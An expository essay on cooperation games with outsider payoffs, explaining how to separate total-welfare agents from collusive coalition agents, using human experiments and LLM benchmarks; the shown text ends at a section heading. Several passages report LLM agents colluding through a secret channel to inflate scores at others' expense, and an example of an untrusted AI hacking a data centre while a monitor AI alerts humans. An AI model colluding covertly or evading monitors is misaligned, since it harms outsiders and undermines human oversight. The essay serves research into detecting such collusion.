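# Games with outsider payoffs: telling prosocial agents from collusive ones

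## Why can't a cooperation score show whether an agent is prosocial or collusive?

Researchers in economics, psychology and computer science often study cooperation with small games in which each player earns more by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all the players earn more if everyone cooperates than if nobody does. Experimenters compute a cooperation score by counting how often a player picks the cooperative move, and many readers take this score as a sign of goodwill. The score doesn't account for people who have no move in the game but are affected by its result.

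In *Not 'Just the two of us'*, Van der Iest, Dijkstra and Stokman (2011) compare a price cartel with a shared fishing ground. Each company in the cartel is supposed to keep its prices high but could gain by undercutting the others. Each fishing crew could gain by catching more than its quota, but if crews do that regularly, the fish population declines. Both situations present the same dilemma to someone who cares only about their own earnings, but cooperation has opposite effects on the public. Consumers pay more when the companies cooperate, and get a stable supply of fish when the crews do. Van der Iest and colleagues concluded that nobody can treat cooperation as the best collective outcome without first asking how it affects third parties.

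Some vocabulary helps here. The companies and the fishers are insiders, players whose choices help decide the outcome of the game. The consumers are outsiders: their payoff depends on the insiders' choices and they cannot influence those choices. The insiders who gain when they cooperate with one another form a coalition. An externality is a gain or loss that the insiders' choices cause to an outsider, so cooperation has a negative externality in the cartel and a positive one in the fishery. Total welfare is the sum of the payoffs of all insiders and outsiders. (Adding payoffs up like this assumes that a unit is worth the same to everyone, which is easy to grant for points in a game and harder to grant elsewhere.)

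### The two basic games

The best-known cooperation game is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation ran an experiment with its payoffs in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police hold two bank robbers in separate cells and a prosecutor invites each to confess. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does. But both do worse if they both confess than if they both keep quiet.

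In this story, a bank robber "cooperates" by saying nothing to the prosecutor. The payoffs do not include the bank or its customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a story with the same structure in which Bill and Rose each own a cap in the colour the other would prefer, and each chooses whether to hand theirs over. The same set of payoffs can therefore describe a pact between criminals or a friendly swap.

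*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026), a benchmark for language models, uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3. Defecting is better against a cooperator (3 instead of 2) and against a defector (1 instead of 0), so a player who wants only their own points has no reason to cooperate. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

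The public goods game extends the same conflict to larger groups. In the three-player version from *CoopEval*, we can think of each player as having one unit to keep or put into a common pot. The pot grows by half and is split equally among all three players, including any who put in nothing. Each player ends up with 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. If only one player holds back, that player gets 2 and the other two get 1 each. Each contributed unit becomes 1.5 for the group, but only 0.5 of that goes back to the contributor.

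### Three kinds of agent

Consider three agents with simple aims:

- A selfish agent maximizes its own payoff only.
- A coalition maximizer maximizes the insiders' summed payoff and ignores outsiders.
- A total-welfare maximizer counts every payoff equally, including the outsiders'.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agent defects. The coalition maximizer cooperates because each cooperative move adds 1 to the insiders' sum, which rises from 2 when neither player cooperates to 3 when one does and 4 when both do. The game has no outsiders, so the total-welfare maximizer maximizes the same sum and also cooperates. In the public goods game, each contribution adds 0.5 to the group's total, so both maximizers contribute every time. A perfect cooperation score therefore can't distinguish an agent that cares about everybody from one that would take from outsiders to benefit its group.

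Now suppose the public also has a payoff, which is 10 when both insiders defect. In the cartel, each company that keeps its price high lowers the public's payoff by 2. In the fishery, each crew that keeps to its quota raises the public's payoff by 2. The public's payoffs are invented for illustration, and the insiders' payoffs come from *CoopEval*.

| Insiders who cooperate | Insiders' payoffs | Insiders' sum | Public (cartel) | Total welfare (cartel) | Public (fishery) | Total welfare (fishery) |
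|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1, 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| One | 0, 3 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| Both | 2, 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 |

The coalition maximizer cooperates in both games because it considers only the insiders' total payoff. The total-welfare maximizer keeps to its fishing quota but breaks the cartel, because a high price adds 1 for the companies and takes 2 from their customers. The selfish agent defects in both games. Scoring the cartel game by cooperation rate would therefore give both the total-welfare maximizer and the selfish agent a zero, and give full marks to the coalition maximizer, which ignores the harm to customers.

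A high score can also come from selfish agents, who have neither kind of generosity but cooperate when the rules make it in their interest. Suppose the two players meet repeatedly, with a probability δ of another round after each one, and the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns 2 per round, or 2/(1 − δ) in expectation. Defecting from the start earns 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ) in expectation. Cooperating earns at least as much whenever δ is 1/2 or more. A contract can make cooperation the selfish choice even in a single round. If both players agree that a defector must pay the other player 2, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does (if both defect, the payments cancel).

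This matters because many tests of AI systems now use games like these. An LLM agent is a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that chooses actions in a situation described to it in words. To have one play a game, experimenters write a prompt describing the rules, the payoffs and whatever the player can observe. They then read the chosen action from the model's reply, which often includes a written reason.

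Tewolde and colleagues ran six language models this way through four dilemmas, including the two described above. In the plain one-shot games, every model always defected. Cooperation appeared once the researchers added repetition, reputations, contracts or a mediator that players could let decide for them, and contracts and mediation worked best. Most of the models' written reasons appealed at least partly to their own payoff. Written reasons are weak evidence of what drives a model's choice, and the models were instructed to pursue selfish goals, so I would not read this as a finding about their natural leanings. Still, the same models can score near the bottom or quite high on cooperation depending on what cooperation earns them, even if they have no concern for others.

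### Defining collusion by who gains and who loses

We can't identify collusion from the cooperative move itself, but perhaps we can from its effects. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues took this approach in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023). *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) describes their reasoning. The usual idea of collusion has three parts: a secret agreement, an intention to work together for mutual benefit, and a benefit that comes at someone else's expense. Foxabbott and colleagues kept only the last part, because victims suffer the same harm whether the colluders act in secret or in the open, and because they did not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions.

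What remains is a comparison between two ways of playing the same game. Call a full description of how every player acts a joint policy. Let π be a baseline joint policy and π′ some alternative to it, and write U(π) for a player's expected payoff under π. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, state the conditions in full. The alternative π′ is *weakly collusive* relative to π if there are at least two colluders and at least one victim, nobody is both, and

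- U(π′) > U(π) for every colluder,
- U(π′) < U(π) for every victim.

In this scheme, an outsider is a player with only one action. *Strong collusion* also requires π and π′ to be Nash equilibria, so no player could gain by changing only their own behaviour. A cartel in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can't be strongly collusive, since each company would gain by undercutting the other. Zeng and Rudzicz test only for the weak form, partly because language models don't necessarily play equilibria.

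The definition does separate the cartel from the fishery. In both cases the baseline is mutual defection, which pays each insider 1 and the public 10. The cartel changes these payoffs to 2, 2 and 6, so it is weakly collusive because both companies gain and the public loses. The fishery's quota changes the baseline payoffs to 2, 2 and 14, so it is not weakly collusive because nobody loses.

Weakly collusive behavior can still raise total welfare. Suppose the insiders' cooperation changes the payoffs from 1, 1 and 10 to 2, 2 and 9, with the outsider's payoff listed last. Both insiders gain and the outsider loses, so this meets the definition of weak collusion, but total welfare rises from 12 to 13. Since the insiders gain 2 between them, total welfare would rise for any outsider loss below 2.

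Total welfare can also fall without weak collusion. If the payoffs go from 1, 1 and 10 to 4, 1 and 5, total welfare drops from 12 to 10, but only one insider gains, and weak collusion requires at least two insiders to gain.

Cases of the first sort are common. A commenter on *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes two friends who talk over a business plan and improve it, to the disadvantage of competing businesses. Most people would call that fair competition. The friends gain and the rivals lose, which is all that weak collusion requires, and if customers get a better product the total may well go up. The definition places no condition on people who are neither colluders nor victims, such as these customers.

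The post gives a more pointed example, in which an untrusted AI tries to hack a data centre, a trusted AI monitoring it alerts human auditors, and the humans shut the first AI down. Compared with a baseline in which the monitor stays quiet, the monitor and the auditors are better off and the hacker is worse off, so they have colluded against it. The post concludes that collusion is a relative term, and cites a 2025 report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which defined it as "undesirable cooperation". I think this conflates two questions. Once the payoffs and the baseline are fixed, the answer to whether the monitor and the auditors weakly colluded is the same for everybody, but the definition of weak collusion doesn't settle whether anyone should object.

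The choice of baseline needs care. Researchers can create one in an experiment. Zeng and Rudzicz had four language models play Liar's Bar, a card game of bluffing and challenges, and offered some of them a secret channel for messaging a partner. Games without the channel were the baseline. When the channel was available, partners promised not to challenge each other's bluffs, and the colluders' average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points per game. Outside the laboratory, nobody can rerun a market without its cartel, so people have to argue about what would have happened.

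Rose and colleagues raise further objections. The definition needs known payoffs, and it isn't clear that language models have consistent preferences from which to derive them. It also sorts players into colluders and victims, although an agent's role may change during a game. Finally, it doesn't require colluders to communicate, so agents that coordinate by accident can qualify. The first objection has less force in a game whose payoffs the experimenter wrote down, though those payoffs are only points and may not match what the agent values. The lack of a communication requirement matters a lot for catching conspirators, but less for measuring the effect on the outsider, who pays the same high price whether or not the companies communicated.

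A bigger limitation for telling prosocial agents from collusive ones is that the definition classifies joint policies rather than agents' aims. In the earlier case, the payoffs move from 1, 1 and 10 to 2, 2 and 9. If each cooperative move lowers the outsider's payoff by 0.5, it raises total welfare by 0.5, because it also adds 1 to the insiders' sum. Two total-welfare maximizers would therefore both cooperate, and so would two coalition maximizers. Under the definition, both pairs have weakly colluded against the outsider, even though the first pair gave the outsider's loss the same weight as their own gains.

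## Which payoffs separate an agent that serves everyone from one that serves its coalition?

To tell agents apart by what they want, we need a way to write their aims down. A simple one is to treat an insider's utility U as a weighted sum of everyone's payoffs:

U = own payoff + a × partner's payoff + b × outsider's payoff

The welfare weights a and b measure how much the agent values one unit of a coalition partner's payoff and one unit of an outsider's payoff, relative to one unit of its own. The selfish agent has weights (a, b) = (0, 0), the coalition maximizer has (1, 0) and the total-welfare maximizer has (1, 1). Other agents may have weights in between, or negative weights if they like to see others lose.

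Schwartz-Shea and Simmons (1991), in *Egoism, Parochialism, and Universalism*, drew the same distinction in words. They pointed out that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma fits both parochialism, the norm that people owe cooperation to their own group, and universalism, the norm that people should restrain their selfish impulses for the good of humanity.

Suppose that cooperating costs the agent c, gives the partner g and takes h from the outsider. Cooperating then changes U by −c + ag − bh, so the agent cooperates when

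ag − bh > c

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma h is zero, so an agent's choices don't depend on b, and a researcher can't learn anything about b by running more rounds.

### Changing only the outsider's payoff

Van der Iest and colleagues built four games that differ only in the payoff to an outsider. In all four, the two insiders get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets nothing and the defector gets $5. One version has no outsider. In another, the outsider gets $2 whatever the insiders do. In the harmful version, the outsider gets $5 if neither insider cooperates, $2 if one does and nothing if both do. The helpful version reverses this, so the outsider gets $5 if both cooperate and nothing if neither does.

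Against a partner who cooperates, cooperating costs a player $2 ($3 instead of $5) and gives the partner $3 more. Against a partner who defects, it costs $1 and gives the partner $4 more. The selfish agent therefore always defects. The coalition maximizer always cooperates, because doing so raises the insiders' total by $1 in the first case and $3 in the second.

The total-welfare maximizer makes the same choices as the coalition maximizer unless cooperation hurts the outsider. In the harmful version, cooperating with a cooperator adds 1 to the insiders' sum but takes 2 from the outsider. Cooperating with a defector adds 3 to the insiders' sum and takes 3 from the outsider, which leaves the total unchanged. Defecting therefore gives a higher expected total if there is any chance that the partner cooperates, and the same total otherwise.

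| Version | Outsider's payoff if both / one / neither cooperate | Total welfare if both / one / neither cooperate | Selfish agent | Coalition maximizer | Total-welfare maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outsider | none | 6 / 5 / 2 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Unaffected outsider | 2 / 2 / 2 | 8 / 7 / 4 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Harmful cooperation | 0 / 2 / 5 | 6 / 7 / 7 | Defects | Cooperates | Defects (weakly) |
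| Helpful cooperation | 5 / 2 / 0 | 11 / 7 / 2 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Only the harmful version separates the coalition maximizer from the total-welfare maximizer. In the helpful version, both cooperate, because the insiders already gain from cooperating and the outsider's gain only gives the total-welfare maximizer a further reason to do so. A move that helps the outsider would separate them if it lowered the insiders' combined payoff. For example, if a move lowers the agent's payoff by 1, raises the partner's by 0.5 and raises the outsider's by 2, only the total-welfare maximizer makes it.

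The harmful version also fails to detect milder concern for the outsider. An agent with a = 1 will defect only if b is above 1/2 when it expects its partner to cooperate, or above 1 when it expects its partner to defect. An agent that values the outsider's dollar at 40 cents would therefore cooperate in both cases, just as a coalition maximizer would.

Van der Iest and colleagues worked from general assumptions rather than a formula like this one. They assumed, for example, that an altruist's utility rises with other people's payoffs. Altruists should then cooperate most when cooperation helps the outsider, less when it has no effect on the outsider, and least when it harms the outsider. Competitive people, who like to be ahead, should show the reverse order.

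### What the students did

In the first study, 176 students at the University of South Carolina each played one version of the game once, for real money. The instructions called the moves Option 1 and Option 2, and in versions with an outsider, the researchers paid a real third person. With no outsider, 30.2% of students cooperated. The rate was 38.6% when the outsider was unaffected, 18.2% when cooperation harmed the outsider and 28.9% when it helped the outsider.

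Only one of the six comparisons between versions was statistically significant, the one between 38.6% (17 of 44 students) and 18.2% (8 of 44), with p = 0.028. It would not remain significant after a standard correction for making six comparisons. Van der Iest and colleagues rejected their hypothesis that externalities affect behaviour.

The study had little chance of detecting such an effect, though, because about 70% of students defected even when there was no outsider, and someone who would defect anyway can't show concern for an outsider by defecting. In the harmful version, defecting helps the outsider but also pays the player more, and the researchers suggested that some students used the outsider as an excuse.

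The tie in the harmful version might also have blurred the result. In a follow-up question, the researchers asked students in the three versions with an outsider to choose again, hypothetically, with the outsider's best payoff raised or lowered by $2. In the harmful version, raising it from $5 to $7 makes defecting strictly better for total welfare whatever the partner does, while lowering it to $3 makes cooperating better for total welfare if the partner defects. Only 21 of the 133 students changed their choice, and no group's cooperation rate changed significantly.

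For the second study, 124 students at the University of Groningen played all four versions for imaginary points. The researchers kept the 73 who answered every question about the rules correctly. They also measured social value orientation, which is how a person prefers to divide payoffs between themselves and someone else. The test consists of nine choices like this one:

- 480 points each (the prosocial answer)
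- 540 for oneself and 280 for the other person (individualistic)
- 480 for oneself and 80 for the other person (competitive)

Cooperation rates were in the same order as before: 35.6% with no outsider, 36.1% with an unaffected one, 26.7% in the harmful version and 33.3% in the helpful one. The overall differences were again not significant, but social value orientation predicted who changed their behaviour relative to the version without an outsider. Students who gave more prosocial answers increased their cooperation more when cooperating helped the outsider, but did not reduce it significantly more when cooperating harmed the outsider. Students who gave more competitive answers reduced their cooperation more in the harmful version.

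The paper's main conclusion follows this pattern, but the pattern depends on the baseline. The game with an unaffected outsider is a better baseline than the game with no outsider, because moving from no outsider to a harmed one also adds a person. Against that baseline, students with more prosocial answers did reduce their cooperation more when it harmed the outsider (coefficient −0.618, standard error 0.301), and the result for competitive answers was no longer significant.

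Even this does not show that the prosocial students were maximizing total welfare. In the example above, 480 each is the most equal split and has the largest sum, so it appeals both to people who dislike inequality and to people who want the largest total. The questionnaire also involves only one other person, so we can't use it to tell whether someone values a partner more than an outsider.

### How much harm to include

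When cooperation harms an outsider, a player may defect out of concern for the outsider or out of selfishness. Delaney and Jacobson (2013) make this point in *Those Outsiders* about a public goods game in which each contributed token earns the insiders 2 cents between them and costs the outsiders 6. Free-riders and altruists who care equally about everyone both contribute nothing. Only altruists who favour their own group have a reason to contribute.

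The same agent therefore also needs to play the game without the harm. The selfish agent still defects, while the total-welfare maximizer now cooperates. It has to be the same agent because comparing two groups, as in the South Carolina study, can at best show that some people respond to the outsider, but not which ones. One choice between two moves can sort agents into only two groups, so separating three types takes at least two such choices.

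The size of the harm matters too. Some agents may follow a rule against hurting outsiders, however much the insiders would gain. In the prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval*, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, so the insiders together gain 1. The game could be changed so that each cooperative move also takes some amount from an outsider.

| Agent | Outsider loses nothing | Outsider loses 0.5 | Outsider loses 2 |
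|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Coalition maximizer | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Total-welfare maximizer | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Coalition maximizer that refuses to harm outsiders | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

All three columns are necessary. Without the small harm, the agent that refuses to harm outsiders looks like a total-welfare maximizer, and without the harmless game, it looks selfish. Without the large harm, the total-welfare maximizer looks like a coalition maximizer.

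There is some evidence that people care about more than the totals. Engel and Zhurakhovska (2014), in *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities*, found that harm to an outsider reduced conditional cooperation (cooperating when one expects, or has seen, others cooperate). They ruled out inequality aversion, reciprocity and a wish for the largest total, and concluded that only guilt aversion could explain their findings. Guilt was strongest when the insiders also raised their own payoff at the outsider's expense, and a single fixed weight b can't represent a motive like that.

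*Parochial Cooperation in Nested Intergroup Dilemmas Is Reduced When It Harms Out-Groups* (Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues, 2018) shows how easily an experiment's design can fail to separate the two explanations. Students in teams of four each chose how many of 10 units to keep, how many to put in a pool for their own team and how many to put in a pool for both teams. A unit kept was worth €1 to the student. A unit in the team pool was worth €2 to the team, and in one version it also took €1 from the other team. A unit in the shared pool was worth €2 in total across both teams.

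Among the 101 students in the first experiment, the average investment in the team pool was 3.72 units when it didn't harm the other team and 2.75 when it did. Prosocial students accounted for the fall, and the more self-interested students invested about the same in both versions. People who maximize total welfare would avoid the harmful team pool, because it creates only €1 overall while the shared pool creates €2. But people who refuse to hurt the other team would avoid it too. The game could separate these two motives only if the team pool created more than the shared pool even after subtracting the harm.

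The outsider's loss at which an agent stops cooperating also depends on how much the agent values its partner, so it doesn't show by itself how much the agent values the outsider. In the *CoopEval* game, an agent that gives its partner and the outsider a weight of 1 each stops cooperating once the outsider's loss exceeds 1. So does an agent that gives its partner a weight of 0.6 and the outsider only 0.2. The second agent values its partner's gain at 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and gives up 1 to cooperate, which leaves 0.2. The outsider's loss, weighted by 0.2, exceeds that once the loss is more than 1.

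Researchers can tell these two agents apart by varying the partner's gain in a game without any harm. If cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 1.3, the (1, 1) agent cooperates and the (0.6, 0.2) agent doesn't. With enough choices of both kinds, researchers can estimate the two weights statistically.

### Inequality aversion

Some people dislike differences between their own payoff and other people's, and this can make them behave like total-welfare maximizers. Engelmann and Strobel, in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, give the standard formula, which comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In words, it is

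U = own payoff − α × (how far others are ahead, on average) − β × (how far others are behind, on average)

Each average is taken over all the other players, counting zero for anyone who isn't ahead in one average and for anyone who isn't behind in the other. The model requires α ≥ β and 0 ≤ β < 1.

In the games of van der Iest and colleagues, an agent with α = 1 and β = 0.7 that is sure its partner will cooperate makes the same choices as a total-welfare maximizer when the outsider is unaffected and when cooperation is harmful. In every version with an outsider, defecting gives the agent 5, its partner 0 and the outsider 2, which is worth 2.2 to the agent. Cooperating is worth 2.65 when the outsider is unaffected, so the agent cooperates, but only 1.95 in the harmful version, so it defects.

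The helpful version exposes this agent, which defects there even though cooperating would help both the other player and the outsider. Cooperating is worth only 2 to the agent because it would put the outsider ahead.

If α is 0.7 instead, the agent cooperates in the helpful version too (2.3 against 2.2), so experimenters need another control. They can raise the unaffected outsider's payoff from $2 to $10 in every outcome. A total-welfare maximizer's choice stays the same, because cooperating changes the total by as much as before. The inequality-averse agent switches to defecting, which is now worth 1.5 against 0.55 for cooperating, because cooperating would leave it further behind the outsider.

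Experimenters should tell players the outsider's whole payoff, not just the loss. Delaney and Jacobson note that how inequality-averse insiders act depends on what they believe the outsiders started with.

Another control is to add an option. In an example from Engelmann and Strobel, the second of three people chooses between payoffs of 9, 8 and 4 and payoffs of 8, 8 and 8. Choosing the equal split could reflect a dislike of inequality, a wish for the larger total or concern for the poorest person. A third option of 11, 10 and 9 would be better for everyone, so anyone who still picks the equal split when it is available must dislike inequality.

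In one set of experiments, Engelmann and Strobel kept the chooser's own payoff constant so that selfishness couldn't affect the decision. 83.8% of students chose the most equal allocation when it also had the largest total payoff, but only 36.7% did when a less equal allocation had the largest total. Many people who looked egalitarian in the first case were probably responding, at least partly, to the total.

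Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, similarly complained that in the games researchers usually study, every sacrifice that helps others also reduces inequality. When they offered subjects small sacrifices that raised the total payoff but increased inequality, about half made them.

Their model also lets the weight on another person's payoff depend on who is ahead. People who dislike inequality put a positive weight on those behind them and a negative weight on those ahead. People who care about welfare put a positive weight on both, though a smaller one on those ahead. An experiment whose outsiders are always poorer than the insiders can't distinguish these two types, so some outsiders should be richer than the insiders.

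### Spite

A spiteful agent, which wants everyone else to lose, defects in all four of the original games, just as a selfish agent does. A game in which helping others leaves the helper's own payoff unchanged separates them, because only the spiteful agent has a reason to refuse. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tests LLM agents in a setting with this property. A refusal could also come from misunderstanding the rules, which is worth checking.

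Spite aimed only at outsiders can look like loyalty to a partner. An agent with weights (1, −1) cooperates in the harmful version, as a coalition maximizer does. In the helpful version, it defects if it expects its partner to cooperate. By cooperating, the agent would lose 2 and give its partner 3, but it would also give 3 to an outsider it wants to hurt.

A more direct control is to offer a way of helping the partner that leaves the outsider alone. Aaldering and Böhm, in *Parochial Versus Universal Cooperation*, do this in a game with two groups of four. Each player decides what to do with 10 units, and the options have these effects per unit:

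| Use of one unit | Own group's total | Other group's total | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Help both groups | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Help own group only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Help own group and harm the other | 2 | −1 | 1 |

With four options, a single decision separates all three basic types. The selfish agent keeps the unit, the total-welfare maximizer helps both groups, and the coalition maximizer picks either of the last two options. Only an agent that wants the other group to lose has a reason to prefer the harmful one. (The other group's members make choices too, so they are not outsiders in the strict sense.)

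In the first experiment, Aaldering and Böhm grouped Americans by political party, and 62 people played this game. On average they used about 3.3 units to help both groups, 2.5 to help only their own and 1.2 to harm the other group while helping their own, and kept about 3. Another 65 people played an older game with no option to help both groups, and they put significantly more into helping only their own group than the first players did. Without that option, some people who would have helped everyone are counted as parochial.

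The weight b can also depend on who the outsider is. Schwartz-Shea and Simmons found that groups held back from serving themselves when they saw the people affected as worthy of help. An experimenter who changes the payoffs should therefore keep the outsider the same.

### Beliefs, shared responsibility and repetition

Players who choose at the same time have to guess what their partner will do. In the version where cooperation harms the outsider, a conditional cooperator who does not care about the outsider might still defect because it expects its partner to defect out of kindness. Its defection would look like concern for the outsider but would be a response to the partner's expected choice.

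Van der Iest and colleagues assumed that players expected the same of their partner in every version. They also argued that people tend to expect others to behave as they do. The second claim undermines the first, because a player whose own choice changes between versions would expect the partner's choice to change as well. Experimenters can avoid the problem by showing the player the partner's move, or by asking the player to choose a response to each possible move.

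An agent's guess about its partner matters even more if a single defection protects the outsider. In *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (2022), the third party can lose only when both players cooperate. Suppose we add a similar rule to the $3 and $5 game, so that the outsider loses $4 only if both insiders cooperate. For a total-welfare maximizer, cooperating with a cooperator then lowers the total by $3, and cooperating with a defector raises it by $3. The agent will cooperate whenever it thinks its partner is more likely to defect than cooperate, and it will then look like a coalition maximizer. If each cooperative move takes the same amount from the outsider, as in the *CoopEval* example, a player can't rely on its partner's defection to prevent the harm from its own cooperation.

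When a game is repeated, cooperating can raise a selfish agent's own payoff, so the agent can look like a coalition maximizer. Because it ignores the outsider's losses, it may cooperate just as steadily when cooperation harms the outsider.

*Conspiracy Against the Public* (2018) compares indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas with and without an externality. Such a comparison can show whether players respond to the harm to outsiders. But someone who cooperates equally in both games might be loyal to their partner or just want the future payoffs. Playing a single round with an anonymous stranger removes the selfish reason to cooperate.

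## Do players cooperate less when their cooperation hurts an outsider?

Experiments with people have had mixed results. Harm to an outsider cut cooperation by three-quarters among players in Bonn. It made no significant difference to cooperation in groups at Georgia State University whose outsiders sat in another room. Among students in Stavanger, it lowered cooperation at first but raised it later. In the four games of van der Iest and colleagues, it had no clear effect on the average player.

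### Harm in a one-shot game

Zhurakhovska (2014), in *Impartial Decision Makers and other Third Parties in Moral and Social Dilemmas*, describes the Bonn experiment, a joint project with Christoph Engel. Two active players each chose once between cooperating and defecting. They earned €5 each if both cooperated and €2.45 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned nothing and the defector earned €10. Three of the four versions also had a passive player, who lost money whenever at least one active player cooperated. The loss was €0.30, €2.10 or €4.80, depending on the version. (Everyone received €10 for turning up, which covered any losses.)

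A single cooperator was enough to cause the harm because the game imitates two firms that compete on price. If one firm keeps to the cartel price, the other can charge a cent less and take all the customers, who still pay almost the full cartel price. Customers pay much less only if both firms abandon the cartel price and start a price war. The instructions did not mention markets, because players might have known that cartels are illegal and defected for that reason.

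Without a passive player, 50% of the active players cooperated. The rate was 35% when the passive player stood to lose €0.30, 20% at €2.10 and 12.5% at €4.80. The drop from 50% to 35% was not statistically significant (p = 0.149), but the drops from 50% to 20% and from 50% to 12.5% were (p ≤ 0.003).

These comparisons also add a third person to the game. The drop from 35% to 12.5% avoids this problem because both versions had a passive player. That drop was also significant (p = 0.009).

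It is tempting to conclude that the players were looking after everyone's welfare. The payoffs, in euros, rule that out:

| Active players who cooperate | Insiders' sum | Total welfare, harm of 0.30 | Total welfare, harm of 2.10 | Total welfare, harm of 4.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.90 | 4.90 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| One | 10 | 9.70 | 7.90 | 5.20 |
| Both | 10 | 9.70 | 7.90 | 5.20 |

A total-welfare maximizer had no reason to stop cooperating, even at the largest harm. If its partner defects, cooperating gives the insiders another €5.10 in total and takes at most €4.80 from the outsider. If its partner cooperates, the outsider loses the money either way, and the player's own move only changes how the insiders share €10. A coalition maximizer would make the same choices, so this game can't distinguish between the two.

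The fall does show that the outsider's loss mattered to some players. It doesn't show that they valued the outsider more than their partner. Take a player who gives both of them the same weight w, and who is sure that the partner will defect. Cooperating costs this player €2.45, gives the partner €7.55 and takes h from the outsider, so the player cooperates if

w(7.55 − h) > 2.45

When cooperation does not harm the outsider, a player cooperates only if w is above 0.32. This threshold rises to 0.34 when the harm, h, is €0.30, to 0.45 when it is €2.10 and to 0.89 when it is €4.80. Someone who gives the partner and the outsider the same weight of 0.6 would therefore cooperate in the first three cases but not in the last.

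Weights like these could explain part of the fall, but probably not all of it. Cooperation had already dropped from 50% to 20% when the harm was €2.10. More than half of the people who cooperate without an outsider would need weights between 0.32 and 0.45 to produce that drop. Other guesses about the partner move both thresholds, but the gap between them stays narrow. A reluctance to cause harm regardless of the totals fits the numbers more easily.

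### Guilt and the power to prevent harm

In their 2014 article, Engel and Zhurakhovska attributed the fall in cooperation to guilt aversion, which economists usually define as a dislike of giving people less than one believes they expect. The thesis chapter doesn't discuss guilt, but we can use its data to check this explanation and the three they rejected.

The table above is evidence against the idea that players want the largest total. Inequality aversion explains the results little better. In the formula from the previous section, β measures how much a player dislikes being ahead. A player who is sure that the partner will cooperate needs a β above 1/2 to cooperate when there is no outsider, and above 2/3 when there is one. The second threshold is the same for all three levels of harm, because the outsider suffers the same loss whether the player cooperates or defects. A player who is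 sure that the partner will defect defects in every version. Inequality aversion could therefore explain a drop in cooperation when an outsider is added, but very little of the drop from 35% to 12.5%.

Reciprocity is harder to rule out. Players might defect when an outsider is at risk because they expect their partner to defect. After each game, the researchers asked the active players to guess how many others in their session had cooperated, and paid them for accurate guesses. Players who expected more cooperation were much more likely to cooperate themselves. With these guesses held constant, cooperation was still 21 percentage points lower at €2.10 and 32 points lower at €4.80 than without an outsider. This is good evidence that expectations don't fully explain the drop, though people who have just defected may adjust their guesses to justify their choice.

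The researchers did not ask what active players thought the passive player expected, and guilt in the economists' sense depends on that belief. So these data can't distinguish guilt from a rule against hurting bystanders. An experiment could separate them by telling the active players what the passive player expects to earn and varying that expectation while keeping the payoffs fixed. The change in expectation would affect the choices of guilt-averse players but not of players who follow the rule.

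We can learn more about responsibility from a second game in the same sessions. The payoffs were the same, except that the passive player lost money only if both active players cooperated, so either of them could now prevent the harm alone.

| Harm to the passive player | Cooperation when one cooperator causes the harm | Cooperation when it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| €0.30 | 35% | 21% |
| €2.10 | 20% | 23% |
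| €4.80 | 12.5% | 4% |

All three rates in the last column are significantly below the 50% from the game without an outsider. Compared with the first game, cooperation fell significantly at the highest level of harm (p = 0.046), fell just short of significantly at the lowest (p = 0.052), and did not change significantly in between. Everyone played this game second, so the order might explain some of the change, although the players had not yet learned any results.

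These choices are even further from total-welfare maximization than those in the first game. When the possible harm is €4.80, total-welfare maximizers cooperate if they think their partner's chance of cooperating is below 5.10/(5.10 + 4.80), or about 52%. Only 4% of players cooperated, so a total-welfare maximizer who predicted this correctly would have cooperated.

A wish to avoid responsibility for harm explains the result better, because defecting guarantees that the outsider loses nothing. Cooperation dropped even when the outsider stood to lose only €0.30, which suggests that the reluctance doesn't depend much on the amount.

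Two other experiments give similar evidence. Zhurakhovska cites work by Matthew Ellman and Paul Pezanis-Christou, in which two players ran a firm whose production strategy affected a passive third player. Firms harmed the outsider less often when the decision was the average of the two members' choices, so that each choice always affected the result, than when the members needed a consensus or one of them was the boss. *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities*, which used a prisoner's dilemma where only mutual cooperation harmed an outsider, found that this harm reduced cooperation particularly among guilt-averse women. Men and women did not differ when there was no externality. That supports guilt as a motive for some people, but guilt-averse people might also be more likely to follow rules against causing harm.

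### Outsiders in the room and outsiders elsewhere

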